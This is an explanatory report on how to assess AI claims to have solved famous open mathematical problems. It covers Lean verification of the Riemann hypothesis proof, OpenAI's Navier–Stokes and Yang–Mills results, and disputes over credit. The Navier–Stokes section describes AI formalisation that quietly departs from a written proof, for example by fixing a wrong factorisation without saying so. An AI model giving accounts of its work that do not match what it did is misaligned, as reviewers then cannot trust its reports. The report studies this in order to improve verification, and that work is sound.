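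- **Named partial results.** If specialists have published solutions to special cases, they probably wanted the whole answer and couldn't get it.
- **Failed attempts.** These are the most direct evidence, but mathematicians rarely publish them, so a judge may have to ask.

One problem on Bloom's site has several of these signs. It asks whether every set of whole numbers whose reciprocals add up to infinity must contain evenly spaced runs, such as 5, 11, 17, 23, of every length. Erdős Problems listed it as open with a $5,000 prize. Bloom and Olof Sisask have proved that the answer is yes for runs of three numbers, and Timothy Gowers, Ben Green and Tao, among others, have published related partial results. An AI proof of the full statement would be much stronger evidence of exceptional ability than answers to a dozen questions that nobody had worked on.

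Signs that people have worked hard on a problem also make a forgotten solution less likely. Specialists who spend years on one follow its literature and would notice a proof. The Riemann hypothesis is the extreme case, because mathematicians could hardly have overlooked a proof after seeking one since 1859. Neglected problems need the longest literature search, even though solving them is the weakest evidence of a system's ability.

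Many problems lie in between, such as Erdős Problem 1196, which concerns sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. According to Nature, people who had tried it began by restating it in terms of probability, whereas a GPT model solved it in its original terms. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who had been unimpressed by earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems, called this one "reasonably interesting".

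In May 2026, OpenAI announced that it had solved the unit distance problem, which has a stronger claim to be hard. Erdős posed the problem in 1946. It asks how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Gowers, a Fields medallist, wrote that he would have recommended the result to a leading journal "without any hesitation". But OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's conjecture, which mathematicians generally believed, so they may have put more effort into looking for a proof than for a counterexample.

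The label "open" on Bloom's site is becoming more informative, because literature searches and AI systems are removing the easy and already-solved problems. Bloom hoped from the start that a core of difficult ones would remain. But people may put less effort into the problems. Alon, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he has stopped trying because "there is no point anymore" now that AI solves them. If others stop too, the fact that a problem stays open for another ten years will be weaker evidence that it is hard for people.

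### Statements published before the solution

A claim is easier to judge when someone other than the solver wrote down the exact problem before anyone announced a solution. Otherwise the solver can choose an easier reading of the question, even by accident. A statement in Lean leaves less room for this than one in English because every term has a formal definition.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection that a team led by Google DeepMind opened in May 2025. The collection contains 1,642 open conjectures written in Lean, alongside solved problems and test statements. Each conjecture has an "open" label and a gap where the proof should go. The change history shows when someone added a statement and whether anyone altered it later. The team also publishes frozen versions, so later corrections can't change what a system had to prove.

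These statements have already helped to settle major claims. After mathematicians heard of a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when polynomial functions can be reversed, a formal proof confirmed that it disproved the version already in the collection. The same happened with the Hopf problem, a question about the geometry of the six-dimensional sphere. For its Navier–Stokes result, OpenAI used the collection's statement with only technical changes, such as notation, so it was proving a statement published by a competitor's project rather than one written to suit its own proof.

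The American Institute of Mathematics has a similar list from a workshop. Problem 17 is the Riemann hypothesis, stated using the definition in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. The list also shows two limits of the method. Several problems, including the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, have no Lean statement there. A missing proof also doesn't always mean a problem is unsolved, since Problem 54 is to fill in a proof that mathematicians already know.

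An advance statement is strong evidence of what the problem was and of what its curators believed at the time, but weaker evidence that nobody had solved it. *Formal Conjectures* takes many of its problems from Bloom's database, so if Bloom has missed an old paper, the Lean version may also wrongly label the problem as open. A judge still has to search the literature, even if the statement was carefully written.

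## Checking that the answer is correct

In September 2018 Michael Atiyah, one of Britain's most honoured mathematicians, presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Gazeta.ru's *Британский Перельман* (2018) reported that the paper was five pages long and the proof 15 lines. Other mathematicians could read it in an afternoon, and they did not accept it. Levent Alpöge's proof of November 2026 runs to about 17 million lines. Nobody could read all of it, but specialists certified it within a day because Alpöge had released it in Lean, so a computer could check every step.

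### How Lean checks a proof

A theorem in Lean consists of a statement and a proof. Here is the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem even_add_even (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) : Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨r, hr⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨r + s, by omega⟩
```

The top line states that a + b is even, given two whole numbers a and b and evidence that each is even. The other lines are instructions for building the proof. A number is even if it equals some whole number added to itself. The instructions call that number r for a and s for b, then use r + s as the corresponding number for a + b. The command `omega` does the remaining arithmetic automatically.

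Lean turns these instructions into a proof term, which records every step of the argument. Evidence that a number is even is a pair containing half the number and a proof that doubling this half gives the number. The proof term for this theorem is a function that takes one such pair for a and another for b, and returns a pair for a + b.

A small program called the kernel then checks that the term proves the statement. Lecture notes from MIT describe the kernel as the only component that anyone has to trust, and call everything else "untrusted search". If `omega` had a bug, or a language model had written nonsense, the kernel would reject the faulty term. The check is therefore the same whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof.

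Every proof also depends on some assumptions. Lean has three standard axioms:

- `propext`: two statements that imply each other count as equal.
- `Quot.sound`: related objects can count as one, as 1/2 and 2/4 count as the same fraction.
- `Classical.choice`: one can pick an element from any collection that isn't empty.

An author can add axioms beyond Lean's standard three, including false ones, or write `sorry`, a keyword that leaves a gap in the proof. The command `#print axioms` lists everything a theorem assumes, including any gap. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* treats a proof as incomplete if the list contains anything beyond the standard three.

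### How a valid proof can prove the wrong thing

The kernel can't tell whether a statement means what its author intended. Take Goldbach's conjecture, open since 1742, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. For an even number n, the correct claim in Lean is

```
∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = n
```

or "there are numbers p and q such that p is prime, q is prime, and they add up to n". Suppose the author types an arrow, which means "if … then", instead of the last "and":

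```
∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime → p + q = n
```

Now the claim is "there are numbers p and q such that, if both are prime, they add up to n". Choosing p = 4 proves it, because 4 isn't prime and in logic an "if … then" claim with a false condition is true. This proof takes a line or two, works for every n and needs no extra axioms. Lean would accept it under the name `goldbach_conjecture`, even though it has nothing to do with Goldbach's conjecture.

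The Lean community warns of similar traps. An author can give the name `TheRiemannHypothesis` to a complicated but different statement, or redefine the whole numbers so that a trivial result looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. In *New Member*, posted in July 2025, Washburn (2025) asked Lean users for feedback on a 9,250-line proof of the Yang–Mills problem, a famous question in mathematical physics, and described it as free of axioms and `sorry`. The proof relied on a framework Washburn had invented. The proof's final theorem is that an object exists with a property called `is_pure_su3_ym`, so a reader has to check how the project defines that property to know what the theorem means.

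The usual protection is to state the theorem using only definitions from Mathlib, which its maintainers have reviewed. The check can then be quick. In *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, recalls receiving a 12-page AI-generated argument and refusing to read it until the sender had put it into Lean. Four hours later he had a 1,076-line file. In less than five minutes, he checked that it would not delete anything on his computer, confirmed that the statement used only Mathlib's concepts and made the right claim, and compiled it.

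### Certifying the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, ζ(s). When s is greater than 1, ζ(s) is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ and so on. Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part and so correspond to points on a plane. There is only one smooth way to do this, and it covers every point except s = 1. The extended function equals zero at every negative even number. The hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2, which would put them all on one vertical line. The positions of these other zeros determine the error in a simple estimate of the number of primes up to a given size, and the hypothesis implies that this error is about as small as it could be.

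The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies Alpöge's proof by four criteria from a 12 November post on Buzzard's Xena Project blog. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge made his discovery late on 15 November, so Buzzard could not have fitted the criteria to this proof.

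**The statement is correct.** Alpöge used Mathlib's existing definition of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. It requires that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. It excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one. Mathlib also contains proofs that its zeta function equals the infinite sum where that sum applies, and that it is smooth everywhere except at 1. Only one function has both properties, so a mistake in Mathlib's definition of the zeta function is very unlikely.

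Dozens of people compiled the library without errors, and all of them obtained the same exported proof, so they were checking the same thing. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* gives its size as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 modules, or files. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files involved were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, which rules out a doctored copy of Mathlib.

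**The code proves that statement.** A library this large could contain a changed definition that no reader would find. The communities therefore wrote a separate file that imports only Mathlib and states the hypothesis, leaving the proof blank. Two independent tools, `comparator` and `con-leche`, then compared this statement with the theorem Alpöge had proved, and both found an exact match. People outside Anthropic have therefore checked the statement.

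**The proof is valid.** Lean files are programs, and a malicious one could interfere with the software that checks it. The checkers therefore worked on an export that contains only the finished proof and can't run any code. Unpacked, it takes up about 62 gigabytes. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had recorded these results by the evening of 20 November:

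| Program | What it checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's compiler | All 175,187 modules | No errors |
| `leanchecker` | Every module again, through Lean's own kernel | No rejections |
| `lean4lean` | Every module, through a separate kernel | Accepted, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps |
| `nanoda` | The full export, through a kernel written in the language Rust | Accepted in about 28 minutes |
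| `con-leche` | The full export | Accepted in just over 3 minutes |
| Older versions of `con-leche` and `con-ron` | The full export | Declined, because they don't support one construction in the proof |

The last result was not a rejection, and the current version of `con-leche` can handle that construction. `#print axioms` listed only the three standard axioms.

The Lean and Mathlib communities include Lean's official kernel among the programs that checked the export, but a news report, *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), notes that Sutherland's log showed this check still running on 22 November. Someone else may have completed it sooner. The discrepancy matters little, because Lean's kernel had already accepted every module separately and other kernels had accepted the whole export.

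Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, an Anthropic product, so relying on his log alone would be a weakness. He also published the files with digital fingerprints and instructions, which lets anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory repeat the work. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo did so and found no errors.

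An error could still survive if every kernel shared the same flaw, or if Lean's logic were inconsistent. Formal proofs address the second possibility by showing that the programs `con-leche` and `con-ron` can't accept a false proof, provided that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is sound. The remaining doubt is smaller than for almost any long proof that people have checked by reading.

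Alpöge's library has five main theorems. One, often called the generalised Riemann hypothesis, extends the result to the Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function. Sutherland's comparison confirmed the statements of all five, but the communities' certificate mentions only the original hypothesis. As unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) points out, the proof doesn't cover the wider families of functions for which mathematicians have made similar conjectures.

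### When the paper and the code differ

Alpöge published code without a full written proof, but OpenAI published both code and a written proof for the Navier–Stokes problem. According to OpenAI, its system proved that a smooth fluid, starting at rest and pushed by a smooth force, can develop a singularity in finite time, where the solution breaks down. This is one of the outcomes the official problem accepts. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that GPT-6 Astra took a further 17 hours to put the argument into Lean and verify it.

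The Lean check does not show that the paper's written proof is correct, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They begin with the school-level problem of proving that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, which factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, but p(0) is 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked the model to put the wrong proof into Lean, it returned a correct proof with the right factors, so the code compiled even though the original proof was wrong.

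They then found differences of this kind between OpenAI's paper and its code:

- Lemma 8.6 of the paper gives an estimate for the solution of an auxiliary equation. To control a given number of the solution's derivatives, the paper needs four more derivatives of the input, while the Lean version needs five. The code therefore proves a weaker estimate.
- Another step limits the effect of pressure in an argument that two solutions must be the same. The Lean version has a different bound, which depends on an extra quantity, and reaches it by a different method. It doesn't use a theorem that the paper cites at this point.

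Bastounis and colleagues trace such differences to the way AI systems formalise proofs. The system revises its code until Lean accepts it, and nothing in this process checks whether the code still follows the written argument. If the written argument contains a mistake, the system has to depart from it to get the code accepted.

The team does not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. Its leader, the Cambridge mathematician Anders Hansen, thinks the Lean code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The published examples show that the code departs from the paper at particular steps, but not that the two follow different plans throughout.

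The Lean proof is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the equations can break down, provided that the theorem is stated correctly in Lean. A mathematician who wants to use Lemma 8.6 in other work still needs someone to review the paper in the ordinary way, because Lean has checked only a weaker version of the lemma.

The study also contains a theorem that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case. Like Majumdar's theorem about certifying AGI, it doesn't rule out checking a particular case, as Hansen's team did.

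### The existence half of the Yang–Mills problem

Yang–Mills theory describes three of the four fundamental forces, and physicists have used it successfully for decades without a rigorous foundation. The prize problem is to prove that the quantum version of the theory "exists and has a mass gap" (Douglas, 2004, *Report on the Status of the Yang-Mills Millenium Prize Problem*). Existence means the equations define a consistent theory without approximations. A mass gap means the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero.

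On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved existence. It gave the 1,147-page proof to five physicists to examine before publication: David Gross, Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. A group of mathematicians advising OpenAI on releasing results called for immediate publication, according to *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, a post by Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University.

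On 10 November the five physicists said they were satisfied. Mint reports that they had checked that the Lean code, about a million lines, corresponded to the problem. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof. They published the code at once but held back the text. Woit reports in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that they released the text later, after much criticism.

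This division of labour is reasonable in principle, because Lean can check the logic and experts can check the statement. But the experts' part was much harder here than for the Riemann hypothesis, which already had a vetted, one-sentence definition in Mathlib. A statement that a quantum theory "exists" has to specify what kind of mathematical object the theory is and which properties it must have, and specialists can disagree about both.

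Woit disagrees. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he quotes the official problem description, which Jaffe wrote with the physicist Edward Witten: "We specifically exclude weak-existence (compactness) as the solution to the existence part". The description allows an exception if other techniques establish properties of the limit, such as a mass gap. According to Woit, OpenAI proved only weak existence and established no property comparable to a mass gap.

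A compactness argument builds a series of approximations, shows that they stay within bounds, and concludes that some selection of them must approach a limit, but it may establish very little about that limit. The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 stays within bounds, but one selection from it approaches 0 and another approaches 1. In physics, the limit could be a theory in which nothing interacts, or different selections could lead to different theories.

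Woit calls OpenAI's claims fraudulent, but his objection is specific and anyone can check it against the official text. On the other side, Jaffe helped write the excluding clause and sat on the committee that accepted the result. Witten called the proof a "very important milestone", though he didn't address the clause in his comments to Mint. The prize problem as a whole remains unsolved, because nobody has proved the mass gap. Whether its existence half is solved depends on whether OpenAI's proof establishes enough properties of the limit. Lean can confirm which properties the proof establishes, but not whether they are enough.

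### Whether a proof that nobody understands counts

James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist, said the solution of the Riemann hypothesis made him "super excited", but that AI's role in it was "slightly unsatisfying". He added that nobody fully grasps the proof so far, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). That includes Alpöge, who told readers he was presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics".

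Mathematicians have previously accepted proofs that no one could check by hand. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to work through nearly 2,000 cases. However, people understood the strategy and left only the cases to the computer. A closer precedent is the theorem that the Fields medallist Peter Scholze asked Lean users to verify because he had lingering doubts about his own proof. Johan Commelin's team confirmed it with only minor corrections, and simplified it, "without fully understanding the proof", according to slides by Lean (2026). But Scholze himself understood his argument. In the case of the Riemann hypothesis, people are certain of the result but don't yet understand the proof.

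Someone who asks whether the hypothesis is true now has a very reliable answer. Many theorems begin with "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and mathematicians can now drop that condition, whether or not anyone can follow the proof. The problem is solved by this standard, which is also the one that matters for judging whether a system has produced something no human had, because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on how well its readers understand it.

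There is still no explanation of why the Riemann hypothesis is true. Mathematicians value a famous proof largely for methods they can use elsewhere. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, who told Scientific American that a proof that is both correct and understood would complete a dictionary between branches of mathematics, "something like a Rosetta Stone". Lean also can't determine whether a result is worth having. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University points out in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* that it would just as readily certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35.

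Rubinstein has circulated a draft explanation of the Riemann proof, and early reviewers told the press that a central idea is to carry over methods from the Weil conjectures, a related set of problems that mathematicians solved in the 20th century. Bastounis and colleagues warn that translating Lean code back into prose can change an argument, just as translating prose into Lean can. A readable account of the proof could therefore contain mistakes that the code does not, so it will need its own checking.

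Understanding matters more for Yang–Mills, because experts have to know a good deal about the object that OpenAI's model constructed before they can say whether it is the theory physicists had in mind. The statement Alpöge proved is short and settled, so people can know what he proved without following his argument.

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these problems, but its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. On 22 November its website still listed the Riemann hypothesis as "Unsolved", according to unwire.hk. The institute could not have changed that label within two days under these rules, so the label shows only that the process is not finished.

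Martin Bridson, the institute's president, said Alpöge's announcement was "of historic significance" but that "the rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era". The institute has not decided whether to award Alpöge the prize. International Business Times reports that no journal had published a complete readable account of the proof by December 2026. Under the current rules, the institute therefore can't consider an award before December 2028. OpenAI has said it will not claim the prize for Navier–Stokes.

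The institute has been flexible about publication before. In 2010 it awarded the prize for the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about the shape of three-dimensional spaces, to Grigori Perelman. He had posted his papers online starting in 2002 and never submitted them to a journal. By the time of the award, other mathematicians had spent years working through his proof and published detailed accounts of it.

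## Separating the system's contribution from people's

A correct solution to an open problem is evidence of an AI system's ability only to the extent that the system produced it. Checking the proof in Lean doesn't show who did what. A judge needs to find out:

- who chose the problem and its exact wording
- who supplied the strategy
- what hints, earlier drafts and published work the model had seen
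- who rejected the approaches that failed
- who wrote the final proof

Rejecting dead ends is a contribution that is easy to overlook. Suppose a model proposes sixteen approaches, only one of them works, and a mathematician with good instincts picks that one. The model had the idea, but the mathematician's choice supplied as much information as four correct answers to yes-or-no questions. If the model instead tries all sixteen and a proof checker rejects fifteen, no person has helped with the choice, though the final proof could be identical.

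### Google DeepMind's scale

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, propose a scale modelled on the levels of autonomy for self-driving cars. They developed it to describe the results of Aletheia, the agent that they also ran on the Erdős problems. Its first part grades autonomy:

| Level | Who supplied the core mathematics | The team's example |
|---|---|---|
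| H, primarily human | People; the AI made minor contributions that they could have supplied themselves | A paper whose authors replaced some of their proofs with an AI proof they preferred |
| C, human-AI collaboration | Both, in an essential way | A paper on networks for which Aletheia outlined the proof and two mathematicians completed it |
| A, essentially autonomous | The AI, without essential human intervention | A formula for "eigenweights", a set of constants in arithmetic geometry |

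The second part grades the importance of the result from 0 to 4, regardless of how people or machines produced it. A level 0 result could be a student exercise, and a level 1 result is new but too slight for a research paper. Level 2 is publishable, level 3 belongs in one of the five leading general journals, and level 4 is a landmark such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

The team rated the eigenweights paper A2, its highest grade for an autonomous result. Mathematicians had calculated some of the constants but had no general formula. Aletheia found one using techniques from a field they didn't know well. People asked the questions, one family of cases at a time, and wrote the paper, but the scale allows an A even when people do both.

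In a reversal of the usual roles, Aletheia supplied the overall strategy and several key intermediate claims for the network paper. Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo then worked out the details and found simpler proofs for some of those claims. Readers therefore couldn't tell whose idea the proof was just from knowing that people wrote the final version.

The scale's weak point is the word "essential". One decisive hint from a person could move a result from level A to level C, which covers everything from one such hint to an equal partnership. Other scales draw the lines elsewhere. At the top level in *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), the human researcher still brings the idea and outlines a plan, including promising directions and approaches that have already failed. A system could therefore reach the top of that scale but only level C on Google DeepMind's.

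Neither scale measures how much mathematics the system starts with. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) contrasts a system that has access to all existing mathematics with an imagined "MathZero", which would start with only the foundations and have to rediscover the rest. Present systems are of the first kind, so even an A means only that nobody helped during the work.

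Feng and colleagues also warn that the people who assign such grades have reasons to exaggerate what AI did. The reason is obvious for AI companies, but mathematicians also benefit, because their work gets much more publicity when they credit AI with part of it.

### What OpenAI proved about Navier–Stokes

The official description of the Navier–Stokes problem lists four ways to win the prize, labelled A to D. A and B require a proof that smooth flows stay smooth forever. C and D require a proof that a flow can break down, and they allow an outside force to push the fluid, as Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced proofs of C and D.

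OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the solution as a vortex that spirals inward and stretches out like spaghetti. Its speed grows without limit in a finite time, while its energy stays finite. An infinite force could produce infinite speed without any difficult mathematics, so the hard part was keeping the force smooth. In OpenAI's solution, the terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity grow very large but balance each other precisely, leaving a smooth force.

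The result left open whether a fluid can break down without an outside force. On 11 September the Clay Mathematics Institute said the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried".

### What OpenAI's staff contributed

The internal model that found the proof had been in training only since 28 August. The winning group had about 10,000 agents working at once, and they reached the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. OpenAI's account answers most of a judge's questions:

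| Question | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|
| Who chose the problem? | Staff started agents on every open Millennium problem and a few others, then moved them to Navier–Stokes |
| Who chose the version? | Staff gave A and B to some groups of agents, and C and D to others |
| Who supplied the strategy? | The agents, whom staff encouraged to explore different approaches |
| What had the agents seen? | A stored copy of the internet, and a solution to a related problem that other agents had found |
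| Who sorted good ideas from bad? | Staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to combine each group's most useful ideas into new prompts |
| Who wrote the proof? | The agents, after which GPT-6 Astra put it into Lean |

The related problem concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity, or resistance to flow. Nearly 100 agents had shown in about 50 hours that such a fluid can break down without an outside force. Staff then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising remaining problem. They also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model partway through.

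Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes the agents as "autonomous" but also as under the "direction" of OpenAI's mathematicians. Both descriptions fit, because the people organised the search and, by OpenAI's account, the agents did the mathematics.

The grade depends mostly on how staff combined the ideas, because the group that found the proof had received the combined ideas in its prompts. If Codex selected the ideas and staff only passed them on, the result is an A. If a mathematician picked out the one idea worth pursuing, that choice may have been essential, which would make the result a C. An A fits OpenAI's account better, but the account isn't detailed enough to confirm it. The result is at least level 3 in importance, and plausibly level 4, since Feng and colleagues list the solution of the Poincaré conjecture, another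 Millennium problem, as an example of level 4.

### The dispute with Buckmaster and Alpöge

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on related equations with Levent Alpöge, who later announced the Riemann proof. Alpöge works for Anthropic but did this work in a personal capacity. With help from AI, they showed that a fluid obeying the Euler equations can break down when a smooth outside force pushes it. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* calls this the forced Euler problem. Buckmaster and Alpöge published the result, with Lean code, hours before OpenAI's announcement.

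Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI heard about the pair's progress in the week before and used their method to solve the full problem (Howlett, 2026, *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*). He has also asked whether OpenAI drew on the drafts the pair kept in Codex. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Axios, 2026) raises the wider question of whether researchers can safely use an AI company's tools for unpublished work.

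OpenAI agrees that a rumour prompted its effort. It says its researchers heard on 1 September that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and realised only later whose work it was. According to the company, neither its staff nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before publication. It contacted the pair after finishing its own proof, offered a joint announcement, and learned only then that they had solved forced Euler rather than Navier–Stokes. OpenAI recognises that the pair solved forced Euler first.

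The two sides also disagree about what happened on calls on 6 September, though this doesn't affect what the model could do. Buckmaster says that Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. Bubeck calls the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Hindustan Times. No independent account of the calls had emerged when The Next Web's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs* appeared.

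The rumour matters more, because even a vague rumour is a hint that a problem may be within reach and worth a large investment. OpenAI says the rumour had led it to believe by 6 September that the pair had solved Navier–Stokes. It doesn't say when the rumour became that specific, or whether anyone had mentioned an outside force. OpenAI says it moved its agents to Navier–Stokes because of its success with the Euler equations. If staff had already heard such details by then, the hint was larger than OpenAI's account suggests.

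Howlett reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof uses a method similar to the pair's, but that its Euler proof is quite different. The similarity is weak evidence of copying, because Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the underlying approach earlier, and OpenAI's agents could have found it in their stored copy of the internet. The official problem also mentions an outside force, so anyone working on C or D would have considered one.

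OpenAI's statements about user data have become much firmer. In September it said that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. According to Hindustan Times, it later said it had investigated and ruled out that Buckmaster's Codex prompts had affected the system, even through training. That conclusion, however, comes from the company's investigation of itself. The Next Web had already described the September assurances as specific but impossible to check from outside.

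Documents could settle most of this dispute:

- The published proofs show how similar the methods are.
- OpenAI's dated prompts and internal messages would show when its staff first mentioned Navier–Stokes and an outside force. The company says it offered to show the pair all its prompts.
- The agents' logs would show whether they read Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers.
- Training records would show whether the pair's drafts, or data derived from them, reached the model.

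If the documents showed that OpenAI had taken the method from Buckmaster and Alpöge, its result would probably drop from an A to a C. The model would still have made a substantial contribution, because the breakdown the pair had published was for a fluid without viscosity. Viscosity tends to smooth out motion, so their result didn't settle Navier–Stokes.

### The later paper on the unforced equations

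On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a separate 79-page paper claiming that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down with no outside force. Understanding AI calls this a stronger result than OpenAI's. It would show that a fluid's own motion is enough to cause a breakdown, a question OpenAI had left open.

Two days later, nobody outside the team had checked the paper. A full check was impossible because one key step depends on numerical data that the team had promised but not released. The problem therefore can't yet be counted as solved. The paper is also not evidence about OpenAI's model, which proved a different theorem two months earlier.

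### Who did what in the Riemann proof

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes at length from a four-page note that Alpöge published with his Lean code. Alpöge writes that he thought of combining two quite different ideas from a simplified "toy setting", and that "I guided us to the right situation analogous to that toy setting". He says that Claude "far outpaced" him after that.

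He started from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, which proves a counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis in a setting where polynomials play the role of whole numbers. Stepanov's method limits how many points an equation can have by using multiplicity, the number of times a polynomial has the same root. For example, (x − 2)³ has the root 2 three times. A polynomial of degree D has at most D roots, counting repeats, so if one can be built that has every point as a root at least m times, there are at most D/m points. With degree 1,000 and multiplicity 20, there are at most 50 points.

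Mathematicians detect a polynomial's repeated roots by differentiating it, but they can't differentiate a whole number. Alpöge's argument replaces multiplicity with a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. He singles out the length of the chain as Claude's idea. To bound a weighted count of the primes up to X, Claude suggested using about √X lifts, or about a million for the primes up to a trillion. Alpöge expects this to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and says Claude produced tens of such steps.

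It is less clear who thought of the chain itself. Hindustan Times credits Alpöge with the idea and Claude only with the chain's length. But in the passage thezvi quotes, Alpöge writes that the ideas from the toy setting "led us to examine chaining theta lifts", and "us" could mean either of them.

Alpöge is also not a fully independent witness to Claude's part. In a footnote, he says he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. He based his description of them on a machine-written summary and warns that it "might make zero sense". Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026) reports that Claude also compiled the note's timeline. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that Alpöge has apologised for a page count in the note that he meant as a joke but many people believed.

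The timeline covers less than six weeks, from a "Stepanov determinant" on 6 October to the generalised Riemann hypothesis on 16 November. thezvi says the first entry was an OpenAI announcement. If that is right, part of the starting material came from another company, and crediting only Alpöge and Claude omits its contribution. Other AI results on the zeta function had appeared shortly before. Aaronson (2026) mentions a proof that the zeros lie at most 3/8 from the line where Riemann expected them, in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*.

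Alpöge says he supplied the approach and Claude supplied steps he had not found, which would make the proof a C on Google DeepMind's scale. It is the clearest candidate for level 4 in importance. The proof is strong evidence that Claude can do original mathematics at the highest level with an expert's guidance, but not that Claude could have proved the Riemann hypothesis alone.

An earlier attempt suggests that the guidance mattered. Anthropic reported in August that it had asked Claude to resolve the hypothesis, and that the model failed but produced a new result about the zeros. Anthropic may have improved the model by November, so the two attempts may differ in more than the guidance. Only a run with the same model and without Alpöge's guidance would show how much difference he made.

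Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a rival draft proof of about 900 pages without AI. He shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement, but he says it still has problems and is far from ready. If it is correct, dated copies could help settle who had the main ideas first. That would affect the claim that no human could have found a proof, but not the question of how Alpöge and Claude divided the work.

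### What nobody can know without the transcripts

OpenAI and Alpöge published their proofs with short accounts of how they found them, but not full transcripts. A proof shows little about how it was found. Alpöge says his Lean code is "full of garbage" and that much of it may be unnecessary, so it is hard to tell even which parts matter, let alone who thought of them.

Credit for the √X step could depend on how Alpöge worded one question. If he asked how long the chain should be and Claude answered √X, the idea was Claude's, but if he asked whether √X would work, Claude only confirmed it. His note supports the first version, but he wrote it from memory and from summaries. Nobody else can tell how many bad suggestions he discarded, or whether "guided" means one good remark or weeks of correction.

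OpenAI's result has the same gap. Without the combined prompts and the messages that led to them, outsiders can't tell whether the staff added any mathematical judgement when they passed ideas between groups.

### What a good record would contain

A record of contributions can establish who supplied which idea, but it can't settle authorship on its own. Feng and colleagues kept AI off their list of authors even for the eigenweights paper, because an author must answer for everything in a paper, including whether it properly credits earlier work. They believe only people can take that responsibility.

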